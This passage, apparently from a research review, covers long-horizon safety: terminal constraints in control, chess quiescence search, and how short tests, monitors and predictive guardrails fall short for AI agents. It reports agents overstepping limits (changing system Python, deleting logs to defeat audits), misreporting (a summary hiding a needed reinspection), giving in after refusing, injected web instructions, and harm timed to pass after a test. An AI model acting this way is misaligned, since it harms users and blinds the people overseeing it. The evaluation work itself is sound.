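| Strict end condition and emergency stop | 70 | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Receding constraint and emergency stop | 77 | 18 | 5 | 3 |

The penalty alone prevented no failures. It lets the controller violate the end condition to make progress towards its target, and sometimes the arm then hits its limit. The receding constraint did best, but its results assume a faster computer than the researchers had. It leaves only one 5-millisecond step to calculate the emergency stop, and the calculation took up to 80 milliseconds.

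*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea with a controller that solves up to 35 planning problems at once, each requiring the arm to be in the learned set at a different step. The controller then chooses the solution that reaches the set at the latest step. In 500 simulations per margin, the failure rate fell from 13.4% with a 2% margin to 1.8% with a 15% margin. Some of the difference may come from the starting positions, which were different for each margin.

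The parallel controller completed more tasks than the receding one at every margin, by 4 to about 12 percentage points. It was not clearly safer, since it failed slightly more often with margins of 2% and 10% and slightly less often with 15%. These tests assumed that the emergency stop could be calculated within 5 milliseconds.

With the 2% margin, the parallel controller's emergency stop failed 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the receding controller. Fontanari and colleagues found that the parallel controller tended to trigger the stop when the first joint was closer to its limit. A learned set can be accurate for most states and still be wrong at its edge, where a controller trying to reach a target near the limit spends much of its time. Optimisation leads the system to the states where errors matter most, as with the world models in the previous section.

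### Quiet positions in chess

Quiescence search, which chess programs run at the end of their normal search, is a looser kind of end condition. Counting pieces in the middle of an exchange gives misleading scores. Suppose a search ends with a queen taking a defended pawn. The program counts a gain of 1 point, but the opponent can take the queen, which is worth 9, so the real result is a loss of 8. Quiescence search continues with captures until neither side has one worth making, and only then counts the pieces. The extra search must end, since there are only 30 pieces to capture.

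A player can be about to lose a piece even when no capture is available, so quiet positions do not form a control-invariant set. In Berliner's example, the bishop was already lost in a position that was quiet by this test. Programmers can add checks and other threats to the extra search, but each addition slows the search and none removes the problem entirely. Programs have an exact end condition only when a few pieces are left, because tables list the correct result of every such position.

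### When the brakes or the road are worse than assumed

An end condition lets a planner stay within the number of steps for which its model can be trusted. But the set of allowed end states also comes from a model, and if that model is wrong, the check can give the wrong answer even when the short rollout is accurate.

Suppose the engineer knows only that the car can slow by between 3 and 5 metres per second every second. A *nominal* end condition uses the average, 4, and requires 50 metres between the car and the obstacle at 20 metres per second. If the car can actually slow by only 3, and it starts braking at 50 metres, it hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second. A *robust* condition uses the worst value in the range and requires 67 metres. On a good road, this makes the car brake much earlier than necessary. On ice, where the value might be 1, even the robust condition fails, and the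 car hits the obstacle at about 16 metres per second.

The proof of recursive feasibility also assumes that the system arrives exactly in the predicted state, which random disturbances can prevent. If disturbances can be of any size, even if large ones are very unlikely, no set of this kind is certain to contain the system.

Knaup and Tsiotras (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, therefore apply the proof to probabilities. Their controller predicts the average state at each step and how widely the actual state may vary around it, and the end condition limits both. The next round starts from the old prediction for that step instead of the new measurement, because a rare disturbance may have pushed the system to a state from which no permitted plan exists. The old plan with one step added then passes as before. At any given time,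 the chance of breaking a limit is guaranteed to stay below a level the designer chooses.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that had to stay within 2 metres of a curved path at speeds of up to 20 metres per second. The controller planned only 0.4 seconds ahead. The robust end condition held for every speed and curve in the permitted range, while the nominal one used the average speed and curve. They ran each version 20 times and counted the runs in which the controller reached a state with no permitted plan.

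| End condition | Runs without a permitted plan at some point |
|---|---|
| Robust | 0 of 20 |
| Nominal | 6 of 20 |
| None | 3 of 20 |

Knaup and Tsiotras explain that the nominal set is not control-invariant when the car's speed or the curve of the road differs from the average. Twenty runs are too few to show that a wrong end condition is worse than none, or that the robust condition is better than none. If the robust condition and no condition were equally reliable, a gap as large as 0 against 3 would arise by chance about 23% of the time. The gap between the robust and nominal conditions is stronger evidence of a difference, because a gap that large would arise by chance only 2% of the time if those two were equally reliable.

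### Limiting the risk one moment at a time

In the car study, the controller allowed a 2.5% chance of breaking each limit on the car's state at any given time. Like the one-in-a-thousand risk discussed earlier, these risks add up over a journey.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, control the longer-term risk with a test that looks only at the next instant. Let $F$ be the probability that the system, from its present state, stays safe for the next $T$ seconds. The designer wants this probability to be at least $1-\varepsilon$. At every moment, the controller must choose an action for which

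$$\text{expected rate of change of } F \;\geq\; -\alpha\,\bigl(F - (1-\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant.

Suppose the target is 90% and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. When $F$ is 95%, it may fall by at most 5 percentage points per second. At 90% it must not fall on average, and at 85% it must rise by at least 5 points per second.

To see why this works, let $m(t)$ be the average of $F$ at time $t$ over everything the random disturbances might do. Averaging both sides of the condition gives $m'(t) \geq -\alpha\,(m(t) - (1-\varepsilon))$. It follows that

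$$m(t) - (1-\varepsilon) \;\geq\; \bigl(m(0) - (1-\varepsilon)\bigr)\,e^{-\alpha t}.$$

If the system starts above the target, the right-hand side is always positive, so the average never falls to the target. This average is also the probability, as judged at the start, that the system will stay safe from time $t$ to $t+T$.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system with a single variable, a target of 90% and a window of 10 seconds. They made each controller take the riskiest action that its own safety test allowed. Their method kept the average value of $F$ close to 90%, while three methods that test only the immediate future let it fall well below that.

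Calculating $F$ still requires long rollouts. The researchers used 10,000 simulated futures for each estimate. A designer can run these simulations in advance if $F$ describes what would happen under a fixed controller. The later paper *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the probability of staying safe under a fixed controller from the probability under the best available controller. The first can be zero while the second is 100%, as with the car 100 metres from an obstacle.

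An error in the model used to calculate $F$ carries over to the guarantee. The proof also requires that a suitable action exist at every moment. After a crash, none exists, because $F$ is zero and no action can raise it. Even when the proof applies, it covers each window of length $T$ separately. With a target of 90% and 10-second windows, a system could have one violation every 100 seconds on average and still meet the guarantee. For a task with a fixed end, Wang and colleagues offer a version in which $F$ covers all the remaining time.

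## What does a clean short test of an AI agent show about a long run?

Chen and colleagues observed an AI agent change the Python version of a whole computer to get one project running. A tester who stopped watching once the project ran would have recorded a success. Other services that needed the old version, including the package manager that installs and updates the computer's software, would fail only when somebody next used them.

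This is the same truncation problem, but the remedies that worked for the car relied on a list of unsafe states, a known $H^*$ and a model of whatever could affect the outcome. People who test software agents usually have none of these.

### What testers of agents do not know

Whether an agent may send a customer list to another company depends on who approved it and whether the approval still holds. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long tasks for agents, therefore checks each action against the permissions in force when the agent takes it. The same request can be acceptable on one turn and a violation a few turns later, for example because the approval has expired or the recipient has changed.

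People also disagree about what counts as unsafe, even when they have the complete record. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of annotators to label 160 test runs as safe or unsafe. Both annotators in a pair used the same written guidelines, but they agreed on only 80% of the runs.

The delay before the harm depends on what other people do. People may not notice the broken package manager until the next software update, which could be tomorrow or next month. Chen and colleagues also mention an agent that cleans up log files, so that auditors cannot later trace what happened. If audits are yearly, the harm can take a year to appear. By then the agent has long since finished its task, so a longer test of the agent would not reveal the problem. The tester would have to keep the computer in normal use and keep watching it.

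Other people can also affect an office computer. Colleagues edit files, suppliers release updates, and attackers plant instructions in web pages. Chen and colleagues argue that because such events can happen at any stage, a forecast over a limited number of steps cannot reliably cover them. Many tests leave these events out by using a simulated computer. In Jia and colleagues' tests, for example, the agent's commands went to simulated tools that returned made-up results. Such tests can be wrong because of model error as well as truncation.

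### Delayed effects, accumulation and changing behaviour

In the Python case, a single action does the damage, but its effect is delayed. A tester can catch the change without waiting by comparing the computer's state before and after the run and noticing the new version number. This comparison is an end condition, like the stopping-distance test for the car. It works only if the tester thought to include the version number.

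Harm can also build up from actions that look harmless one at a time. Asif and colleagues describe an office assistant whose user first asks for a summary of a sales report. The user may then ask for individual customers' records, claim that a manager has approved this, and ask the assistant to send the data outside the company. Each of the assistant's tasks is normal office work, but together they cause a data breach.

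One of Jia and colleagues' test runs shows how quickly this can happen. The agent was handling a building permit. On the first turn, which is all a one-turn test would have covered, it sensibly looked up the records, which showed that the building still needed a fire-safety reinspection. On the second, it wrote a summary stating that it had found nothing to block the permit. On the third, under pressure from a simulated user, it moved the permit to its final stage.

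An agent may also follow a rule at the start of a long session and break it later, although the task is the same. Asif and colleagues include a measure of cases where an agent first refuses a request and later gives in. Their tests last 14.7 turns on average, and their preliminary results for 13 models include unsafe outcomes that appeared only after several safe steps.

### What a hundred clean runs rule out

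Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 tasks of 10 steps each and sees no failures. The simplest way to extrapolate is to assume that every step carries the same risk $p$, whatever happened before. The chance of seeing 1,000 clean steps is then

$$(1-p)^{1000}.$$

With $p = 0.3\%$, the chance of a clean result is about 5%. A higher risk would make a clean result even less likely, so the tester can rule out risks above about 0.3% per step with 95% confidence.

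An agent with a 0.3% risk of failure per step still has a 95% chance of failing during a run of 1,000 steps. The whole test also had 1,000 steps, so such an agent would have had the same 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure as it has of getting through the long run.

The true risk may be far lower, or even zero, but 100 short runs are too few to show that. The table gives the upper limits on the risk for larger tests, again with 95% confidence and no failures.

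| Clean 10-step runs | Highest risk per step | Highest risk over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.030% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.0030% | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.0010% | 1% |

The tester could also reach the last row with 300 clean runs of 1,000 steps each. If the risk is the same at every step, short runs are as informative as long ones with the same total number of steps. If later steps are riskier, short runs can be badly misleading because they end before reaching those steps.

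The calculation also treats every step as separate evidence. If success depends mainly on the task, the tester has 100 observations rather than 1,000, and the clean result shows only that the agent fails on fewer than about 3% of such tasks.

### Risks that shrink over time

An agent might become safer the longer it runs, for instance because it has already dealt with the difficult parts of a task. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove that a shrinking risk is not always enough to prevent eventual failure. They count opportunities to break a rule, such as requests to delete a file, so a long conversation may contain only a few. Let $h_k$ be the risk of a violation at opportunity $k$, given that the agent has been safe so far. Suppose this risk is at least $\varepsilon_k$ whatever the earlier history. The chance that the agent is still safe after $n$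 opportunities is then at most

$$(1-\varepsilon_1)(1-\varepsilon_2)\cdots(1-\varepsilon_n) \;\leq\; e^{-(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_n)}.$$

If the sum in the exponent grows without limit, the right-hand side falls to zero, so a violation is certain to happen eventually. The proof does not require the agent's actions to be independent of one another.

For example, let the risk at opportunity $k$ be $1/(k+1)$, which gives 50%, 33%, 25% and so on. The chance of remaining safe is

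$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Only 1% of runs are still safe after 99 opportunities, and every run eventually fails, although the risk keeps falling towards zero.

Now let the risk be $1/(k+1)^2$, which gives 25%, 11%, 6% and so on. The chance of remaining safe is $(n+2)/(2(n+1))$, which approaches one half, so half of the runs never fail. In Shen and colleagues' example of a risk that shrinks fast enough, the risk starts at 50% and halves each time, which leaves about 29% of runs safe forever.

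A short test cannot show which pattern an agent follows. The three agents in the next table have the same chance of failing over ten steps, about 1%, but very different chances of failing over a long run.

| Risk at step $k$ | Still safe after 10 steps | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 99% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| $1/(k+1000)$ | 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% for ten steps, then none | 99% | 99% | 99% |

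Shen and colleagues do not claim that every agent must eventually fail. The risk can drop to zero if the agent reaches a state in which no later violation is possible. Clearing the conversation or repeating the rule may also reduce the risk enough that the theorem's conclusion no longer follows. The theorem applies only to an agent that has endless new opportunities to break the rule, while a real agent may finish its work long before the cumulative risk becomes large.

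### Harm timed for after the test

These calculations all treat failure as an accident whose risk early in a run is at least loosely related to its risk later on. That relation doesn't hold for a plan that causes harm at step 11, which has no chance of failing in the first ten steps and is certain to fail in the next one. Even a million clean ten-step runs would not rule out such a plan.

The 0.3% limit doesn't apply in this case because it assumes the same risk at every step. Such a plan can arise without an attacker, as happened with the chess programs. The tester has to run the agent for longer or examine what the plan has set up by the time the test ends.

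### Calls that pass one by one

The shortest possible check covers one action at a time. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of check on AI agents that do scientific research with specialised software tools. A monitor from an earlier safety system reviewed every *tool call*, a single request from the agent to a tool. The researchers collected 80 cases in which the monitor approved every call but GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the whole sequence unsafe.

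A verifier that checks each proposed call together with all the earlier ones caught 63 of the 80 cases (79%). The rate ranged from 64% in information science to 83% in biology and medicine, though each field had only 9 to 18 cases. The verifier checks the history but does not simulate what comes next. This can be enough when harm builds up over several actions, because the verifier can still stop the call that completes the sequence. But it would not be enough in the Python case, where nothing in the history before the change looks suspicious.

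The 80 cases show that a monitor can approve every part of a sequence that a judge finds dangerous as a whole. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the benchmark consists of high-risk tasks. The results also depend on GPT-4o's judgment. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its scores correlated with human labels at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only 0.62 in materials science and physics.

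### Four turns against ten

Jia and colleagues compared short and long tests by running 180 scenarios twice, once with a limit of four turns and once with a limit of ten. On each turn, a simulated user sends a message and the agent responds, often with a tool call. They kept the model, the instructions and the definition of unsafe behaviour the same in both runs. They used five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

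| Scenarios | Unsafe, up to 4 turns | Unsafe, up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| All 180 | 78 (43.3%) | 89 (49.4%) |
| Long-Horizon Instability (35) | 22 (62.9%) | 28 (80.0%) |
| Objective Drift (35) | 22 (62.9%) | 22 (62.9%) |
| The other 14 categories (110) | 34 (30.9%) | 39 (35.5%) |

In Long-Horizon Instability tasks, errors accumulate and the agent skips the checks that would reveal them, while in Objective Drift tasks it gradually replaces its original goal with another. If length did not matter, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the overall one 3.5% of the time, and one at least as large as that for Long-Horizon Instability 3.1% of the time. A strict correction for testing several categories would make both results inconclusive. But Jia and colleagues had included extra scenarios for Long-Horizon Instability because they expected it to depend on length, so they did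 not single it out after seeing the results.

Their totals and p-values imply that 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe with the higher limit and six went from unsafe to safe. A longer run should not undo an earlier violation, so those six presumably reflect chance differences between runs or inconsistent judging. Long-Horizon Instability also found six changes, but all were towards unsafe behaviour.

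The short test still found most of the problems. Of the 89 scenarios that were unsafe with up to ten turns, 72 were already unsafe with up to four. Jia and colleagues also analysed 170 unsafe runs from their main tests, and in 93 of them the agent first went wrong within two turns.

A forecast that assumed a constant risk per turn would have been much too high here. A 43.3% failure rate over four turns corresponds to about 13% per turn, which would give 76% over ten turns, but the actual figure was 49.4%. One likely reason is that the scenarios differ, so agents fail early in the ones they handle badly and last longer in the rest. Some runs also ended before they reached the limit.

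GPT-5.4 played a user who tried on every turn to persuade the agent to misbehave and adapted to its answers, so the ten-turn runs contained up to six more attempts than the shorter runs. The increase may come from the extra attempts, the longer history or both. Adding six turns of harmless conversation to the shorter runs, without adding attempts, would separate the two effects.

GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the five models tested. Individual human annotators agreed with its verdicts 78% of the time, and when both annotators gave the same label, GPT-5.4 matched them 85% of the time. Random mistakes by the judge would affect short and long runs alike and would tend to hide a difference between them, but a judge that becomes stricter as the record gets longer could create a false one. The annotators checked only four-turn runs, so their labels cannot rule this out.

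### A rule that loses its effect in a long conversation

Shen and colleagues used neither persuasion nor an automated judge. In one of their tests, a user asks an agent to delete a file of experimental data but to make a backup first. The conversation then turns to unrelated subjects, such as Kyoto's writers and Bauhaus architecture, for 84 messages before the user asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file. In one version the user repeats the backup rule, and in the other the agent has to remember it.

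The researchers built 103 such cases, involving email, finance, files and other everyday computer work. They ran each case five times with a short history and five times with a long one of about 6,000 tokens (words or word fragments). A program checked whether the agent completed the task and whether it followed the rule. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule.

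| | Rule repeated | Rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Shen and colleagues also use a stricter measure called GHOST. It counts a failure only if, with the long history, the agent completes a case unsafely when the user does not repeat the rule but completes the same case safely when the user does. The rate was 11.5% of comparisons for GPT-5.5 and ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% for the other six models.

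GPT-5.5 broke the backup rule only 1.0% of the time when the same wording followed a short history, so the long conversation made the difference. If the model had taken the user's omission of the rule to mean that the user had dropped it, it would have broken the rule often after a short history too. Shen and colleagues suggest that additional text may reduce the share of the model's attention that goes to the rule, though their experiment does not test this explanation.

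The 95% confidence interval for the 11.5% figure runs from 6.4% to 17.1%. It is this wide because five runs of the same case tend to have similar results. Treating all 515 comparisons as independent would have given an interval of about 9% to 14%, overstating the estimate's precision.

The experiment tested only two lengths of history, so it cannot show how the risk changes as a conversation continues. Each case also had just one sensitive action. The results therefore do not establish that real agents meet the theorem's condition, which requires a lower limit on the risk at every later opportunity.

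The researchers also tried a safeguard that stores the user's rules, inserts the relevant ones when a task resumes and checks each action before the agent carries it out. With this safeguard, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 515 runs, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. Because those runs covered 103 different cases, the true failure rate on cases of this kind could still be up to about 3%.

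Shen and colleagues found the problem without a long run. They wrote the history in advance and let the agent act only at the end, for at most five rounds of model output. A short test can therefore provide evidence about a long run if it starts from a situation that normally arises late. But the tester has to guess which situations to prepare, and may not think of the ones that matter.

### A shared pool over 120 rounds

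The longest of these experiments uses a game called GovSim, in which five agents draw on a shared resource that grows back after each round. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used copies of one language model as the agents and did not let them communicate. The resource pool held up to 100 units and collapsed permanently if it fell below 5. A normal game lasts at most 12 rounds, but the researchers extended it to 120.

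The best method tested asked each agent to work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource. In an ordinary round, the agents together took almost exactly half of the pool, or about 10 units each when it was full, and the pool then grew back. But half of the runs had ended by round 12 in a version of the game called Pasture, and by round 28 in another, Pollution. The collapse came in a single round, when the agents divided up the whole pool instead of the half that would grow back.

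This looks more like a small recurring risk than a gradual decline. A constant risk of 2.4% per round would end half of the runs by round 28. About three quarters would get through a 12-round test, but only about 5% would last 120 rounds. The median failure round alone does not prove that the risk was constant, but it shows that a run can look sustainable shortly before it fails.

In a third version, Fishery, the pool stayed full until the agents used it up in the final rounds. Yuan and colleagues do not count this as a failure. The agents knew when the game would end, and anything left in the pool would then be worthless. But a tester who stopped watching before the final rounds would have seen only restraint and could not have predicted the ending from it.

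The experiment used one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in a game with simple rules, so the collapse rates do not apply to agents doing office work. Emergence World, a company's simulation of AI agents, has a small sample, so it is useful for identifying possible ways that long runs go wrong but not for estimating how often they do.

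## Do safeguards that predict later consequences make AI agents safer?

Developers can also check an agent while it works. In several studies from 2026, predictive guardrails, which forecast the consequences of an action before allowing it, greatly reduced unsafe behaviour. In other tests, the guardrails helped less, sometimes made results worse, and kept agents from finishing many tasks. Hardly any of this evidence concerns harm that appears after the agent has finished.

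### From proposed action to decision

SafePred, which Chen and colleagues introduced in February 2026, protects agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one of their cases, an agent had to run a script that required an administrator password, and it was about to enter the made-up password "password". The guardrail works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, in this case entering the password.
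2. A language model serves as the world model. It reads the task, the current screen, up to seven earlier steps and the proposed action. It then predicts how the screen will change and describes the long-term effects. Here it warned that the password could later be exposed in logs, scripts or shared code.
3. The same model compares its prediction with written safety rules, lists the rules the action would break and gives a risk score.
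4. If the risk is low, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise it receives an explanation and a suggestion, and revises the action or its plan for the rest of the task. In this case it stopped at the password prompt and waited for the user.

For the long-term forecast, the model describes in words whether the action helps the task, whether it could block later steps and whether it would be hard to undo. Chen and colleagues chose this over a rollout because a simulation of a fixed number of steps could miss attacks and other outside events. The model also never uses one predicted screen to predict the next, so errors cannot build up from step to step.

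This kind of forecast does not stop after a set number of steps, so an attacker cannot time the harm to fall just after the last simulated step. But a harmful action still passes if the model fails to predict its effects, so the main danger is model error rather than a forecast that ends too early.

### SafePred's results on long-term and short-term risks

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. They used 100 computer tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark and 84 web tasks from WASP, in which attackers plant instructions in web pages. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

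| Tasks | Followed the rules, no guardrail | Followed the rules, SafePred | Also completed, no guardrail | Also completed, SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risk, OS-Harm (44) | 41 | 44 | 10 | 11 |
| Short-term risk, OS-Harm (56) | 46 | 55 | 12 | 23 |
| Short-term risk, WASP (84) | 46 | 82 | 43 | 81 |

The 11 in the first row differs from the 34% that Chen and colleagues report for the long-term tasks. Their figure is not a whole number of tasks out of 44, and it matches their result for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. Of those 34 successes, 23 were on short-term tasks, which leaves 11 for the long-term ones.

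SafePred's results are strong for short-term risks but provide little evidence about long-term ones. The agent broke the rules in only three of the 44 long-term tasks without a guardrail, and in none with SafePred. If SafePred made no difference, a gap this large would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time. When the researchers removed the long-term forecast, compliance on these tasks fell back to about 93%, again a difference of three tasks.

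In some of the long-term tasks, an action could hide later problems or make it harder for people to audit the agent's work. A language model judged whether the agent followed the rules during the task, but the evaluation did not check whether harm followed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks barely represent delayed or cumulative harm.

SafePred nearly doubled token use on OS-Harm and roughly tripled the running time. HarmonyGuard, a guardrail without forecasts, was just as slow, but it did not improve compliance on the long-term tasks and cut the number of successful ones from ten to three.

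### Training the forecast and the verdict together

The main version of SafePred uses a general-purpose model that was not specially trained to forecast. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model, Vanguard, both to forecast what an agent will do and to judge whether the run is safe. Vanguard first reads the user's request and the record of the run so far, and writes a few factual sentences about what the agent will probably do next. It then reads this forecast along with the record and labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, and only the "unsafe" label stops the agent.

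Training rewarded a forecast for resembling what the agent did next and for helping the model reach the right verdict. Both matter because a forecast can be mostly accurate but omit the detail that determines the verdict. For example, it might correctly predict that the agent will send an email but not mention that the recipient is outside the company. When the researchers trained forecasting and judging separately, the average rate of unsafe outcomes on three benchmarks was 25.4%, compared with 7.2% for the full method.

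Across four benchmarks, Vanguard reduced the average rate of unsafe outcomes from 39.7% to 7.1%, while the other guards averaged 23.0%. On LPS-Bench, whose computer tasks include risks from delayed consequences, the rate fell from 84.2% to 7.5%. The next table shows how much the forecasts contributed on three of the benchmarks. Its last column covers harmless tasks, which the researchers measured only on AgentDojo.

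| Version of Vanguard | Unsafe outcomes | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained to forecast | 14.9% | 53% |
| Trained to forecast, but forecast left out in use | 12.3% | 56% |
| Full version | 7.2% | 68% |
| Given a summary of what really happened next | 5.2% | – |

Forecasting therefore halved the unsafe outcomes and helped the agent complete more harmless tasks, but most of the protection did not depend on forecasting. Without any guard, the average rate of unsafe outcomes on these three benchmarks must have been at least 28%, because LPS-Bench alone contributes that much. The version that never learned to forecast cut this to 14.9%.

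Vanguard was much weaker early in a run. Given only the first quarter of each LPS-Bench run, it still let 49.8% of cases end unsafely, compared with 33.2% for Qwen3Guard, a moderation model without this training in forecasting. Vanguard's advantage on LPS-Bench came later, when there was more evidence of the agent's plan. Xiong and colleagues trained each version only once, on simulated runs.

### A running estimate of risk

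Writing out a forecast for every action takes time. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a small network that keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the run and updates it at every step. For each proposed action, the network predicts the next summary and calculates two scores, one for immediate danger and one for signs that the run is heading towards danger.

Suppose an agent finds an internal file, copies it to a workspace folder and creates a public link to it. Creating the link is the hazardous step, and the earlier steps look routine. In training, the second score's target is 1 for the hazardous step and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before and 0 for anything earlier.

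DreamGuard tracks the second score with two averages, a short-term one and one that fades more slowly. It then combines them with the immediate danger score. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the three values and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ their weights, the combined risk is

$$S = 1-(1-w_1p_1)(1-w_2p_2)(1-w_3p_3).$$

If all weights are 1 and the values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, $S$ is about 0.61, so several weak signs can add up to a strong warning. The guardrail blocks the action if the immediate score is high, pauses the agent if only $S$ is high, and otherwise lets the agent continue. The researchers set both thresholds using safe runs, to limit false alarms.

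On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of gradually developing risks, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. It intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the first hazardous action. Each check took about 27 milliseconds, compared with almost 8 seconds for SafePred. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, which would give the 96.3% a confidence interval from 81% to almost 100%. DreamGuard had also trained on other runs from SafetyDrift. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark it had not trained on, it intervened before the first hazardous action in only 35% of unsafe runs.

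Lin and colleagues also ran a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases.

| Guardrail | Unsafe cases handled safely (of 48) | Harmless tasks completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

TS-Guard judges proposed actions without forecasting their consequences, yet it handled only three fewer unsafe cases than DreamGuard. SafePred made the agent safer, but the agent completed 14 fewer harmless tasks, whereas in Chen and colleagues' tests SafePred increased task success. The use of different agents may partly explain this difference. GPT-4o completed only 22% of the OS-Harm tasks without help, so a guardrail's suggestions could improve its work. GPT-5.1 already completed 94% of the harmless tasks, so there were more successful runs for interruptions to disrupt.

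### Advice against a binding check

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested in November how much influence a forecast should have. They compared three settings:

- With no prediction, the agent relies on its own reasoning.
- With advisory prediction, the agent can ask for a forecast but doesn't have to ask for one or follow it.
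- With binding prediction, a guardrail checks proposed actions and blocks those it considers too risky. The agent can then suggest another action, which goes through the same check.

They used two simulated environments. One, from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), consists of digital office work with rules about which tools and data an agent may use. The other, IS-Bench, consists of household tasks. Four models were each used as the agent.

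With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent in the digital environment, binding prediction raised the safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100, while task completion fell from 83.6 to 82.4. The researchers then kept the agent the same and changed the forecasting model.

| Forecasting model | Setting | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | No prediction | 78.8 | 84.1 |
| | Advisory | 72.9 | 85.2 |
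| | Binding | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No prediction | 77.4 | 84.8 |
| | Advisory | 72.6 | 84.0 |
| | Binding | 81.1 | 82.3 |

Advice lowered the safety score by about 5 to 6 points, while binding checks raised it by about 3 to 4. The smaller gains are uncertain because scores also vary between runs, presumably by chance. The three scores for the setting without prediction range from 76.8 to 78.8, even though the forecasting model plays no part in that setting.

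Giving forecasts more influence did not consistently improve safety across the four agents and both environments, and it sometimes reduced task completion. Binding prediction used about 6.3 times as many tokens as no prediction on the digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

Advice often changed an agent's next action but rarely turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Agents could also treat a favourable forecast as permission to act. In one case, an agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report because the filing could not be undone. The forecast gave a risk of zero, the agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

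A check that can block an agent's actions can fail too. In a household task, the guardrail stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and told it to switch the strip off first. The simulated strip had no working switch, so the attempt failed and the agent proposed pouring again. This time the guardrail rated the risk at 0.45, below its limit of 0.7, and allowed the action. The strip was still live, and the safety check failed.

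### How far ahead the forecasts hold up

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately, using recorded runs. They showed the forecaster a run up to a certain point and a proposed action, and it had to predict whether that action, or one particular later action, would break a rule. Counting the proposed action as the first, the predictions went up to the sixth action on digital tasks and the third on household tasks.

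For safety, the most important measure of a forecaster is *recall*, the share of risky actions that it identifies. A forecaster can have high overall accuracy but low recall. If 10 of 100 actions are risky, a forecaster that never gives a warning is 90% accurate but has a recall of zero.

Several models missed a much larger share of risky actions after the first one, even when their accuracy barely changed. The decline in recall was uneven, and some models recovered on later household actions. Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed fairly stable when it predicted later risks directly.

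The researchers compared this direct method with forecasting the run one step at a time, and neither was consistently better. When Qwen3.5-27B had the full rules and predicted the sixth digital action, the step-by-step method had higher accuracy but lower recall. SafePred may therefore save computation by avoiding step-by-step simulation, but these results do not show that avoiding it makes late risks easier to predict.

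The test is demanding because predicting the fourth action requires predicting what the agent will choose to do in the next three. A forecaster can predict the consequences of the first action perfectly and still be wrong about what the agent does next. The test also covers only one action at a time, so it does not measure whether a forecaster can recognise that harm will happen at some point.

### Why corrupted forecasts could still improve safety

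If a guardrail helps because its forecasts contain useful information, spoiling that information should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tested this under binding prediction. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains folders. In another, they reversed the forecasts, so the guardrail blocked actions it had judged safe and allowed those it had judged risky. They also replaced the forecast with a real test, running the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B on digital tasks.

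| Information given to the guardrail and agent | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Forecast with an unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a real test in a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Giving the agent an unrelated explanation did not remove the safety gain, so the gain did not depend on the agent understanding the forecast. The forecast's risk judgment may still have mattered, because the guardrail kept the original judgment and could use it to block dangerous actions. The original explanation did seem to help the agent find another way to finish the task, since completion fell by more than 10 points without it.

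The simpler explanation for the high safety score with reversed forecasts is that the guardrail kept the agent from doing much at all, including breaking rules. Most proposed actions are presumably harmless, and reversed forecasts lead the guardrail to block them. With Gemini-3.7-Flash as the agent, reversed forecasts gave a perfect safety score of 100 but a task completion score of 4.7.

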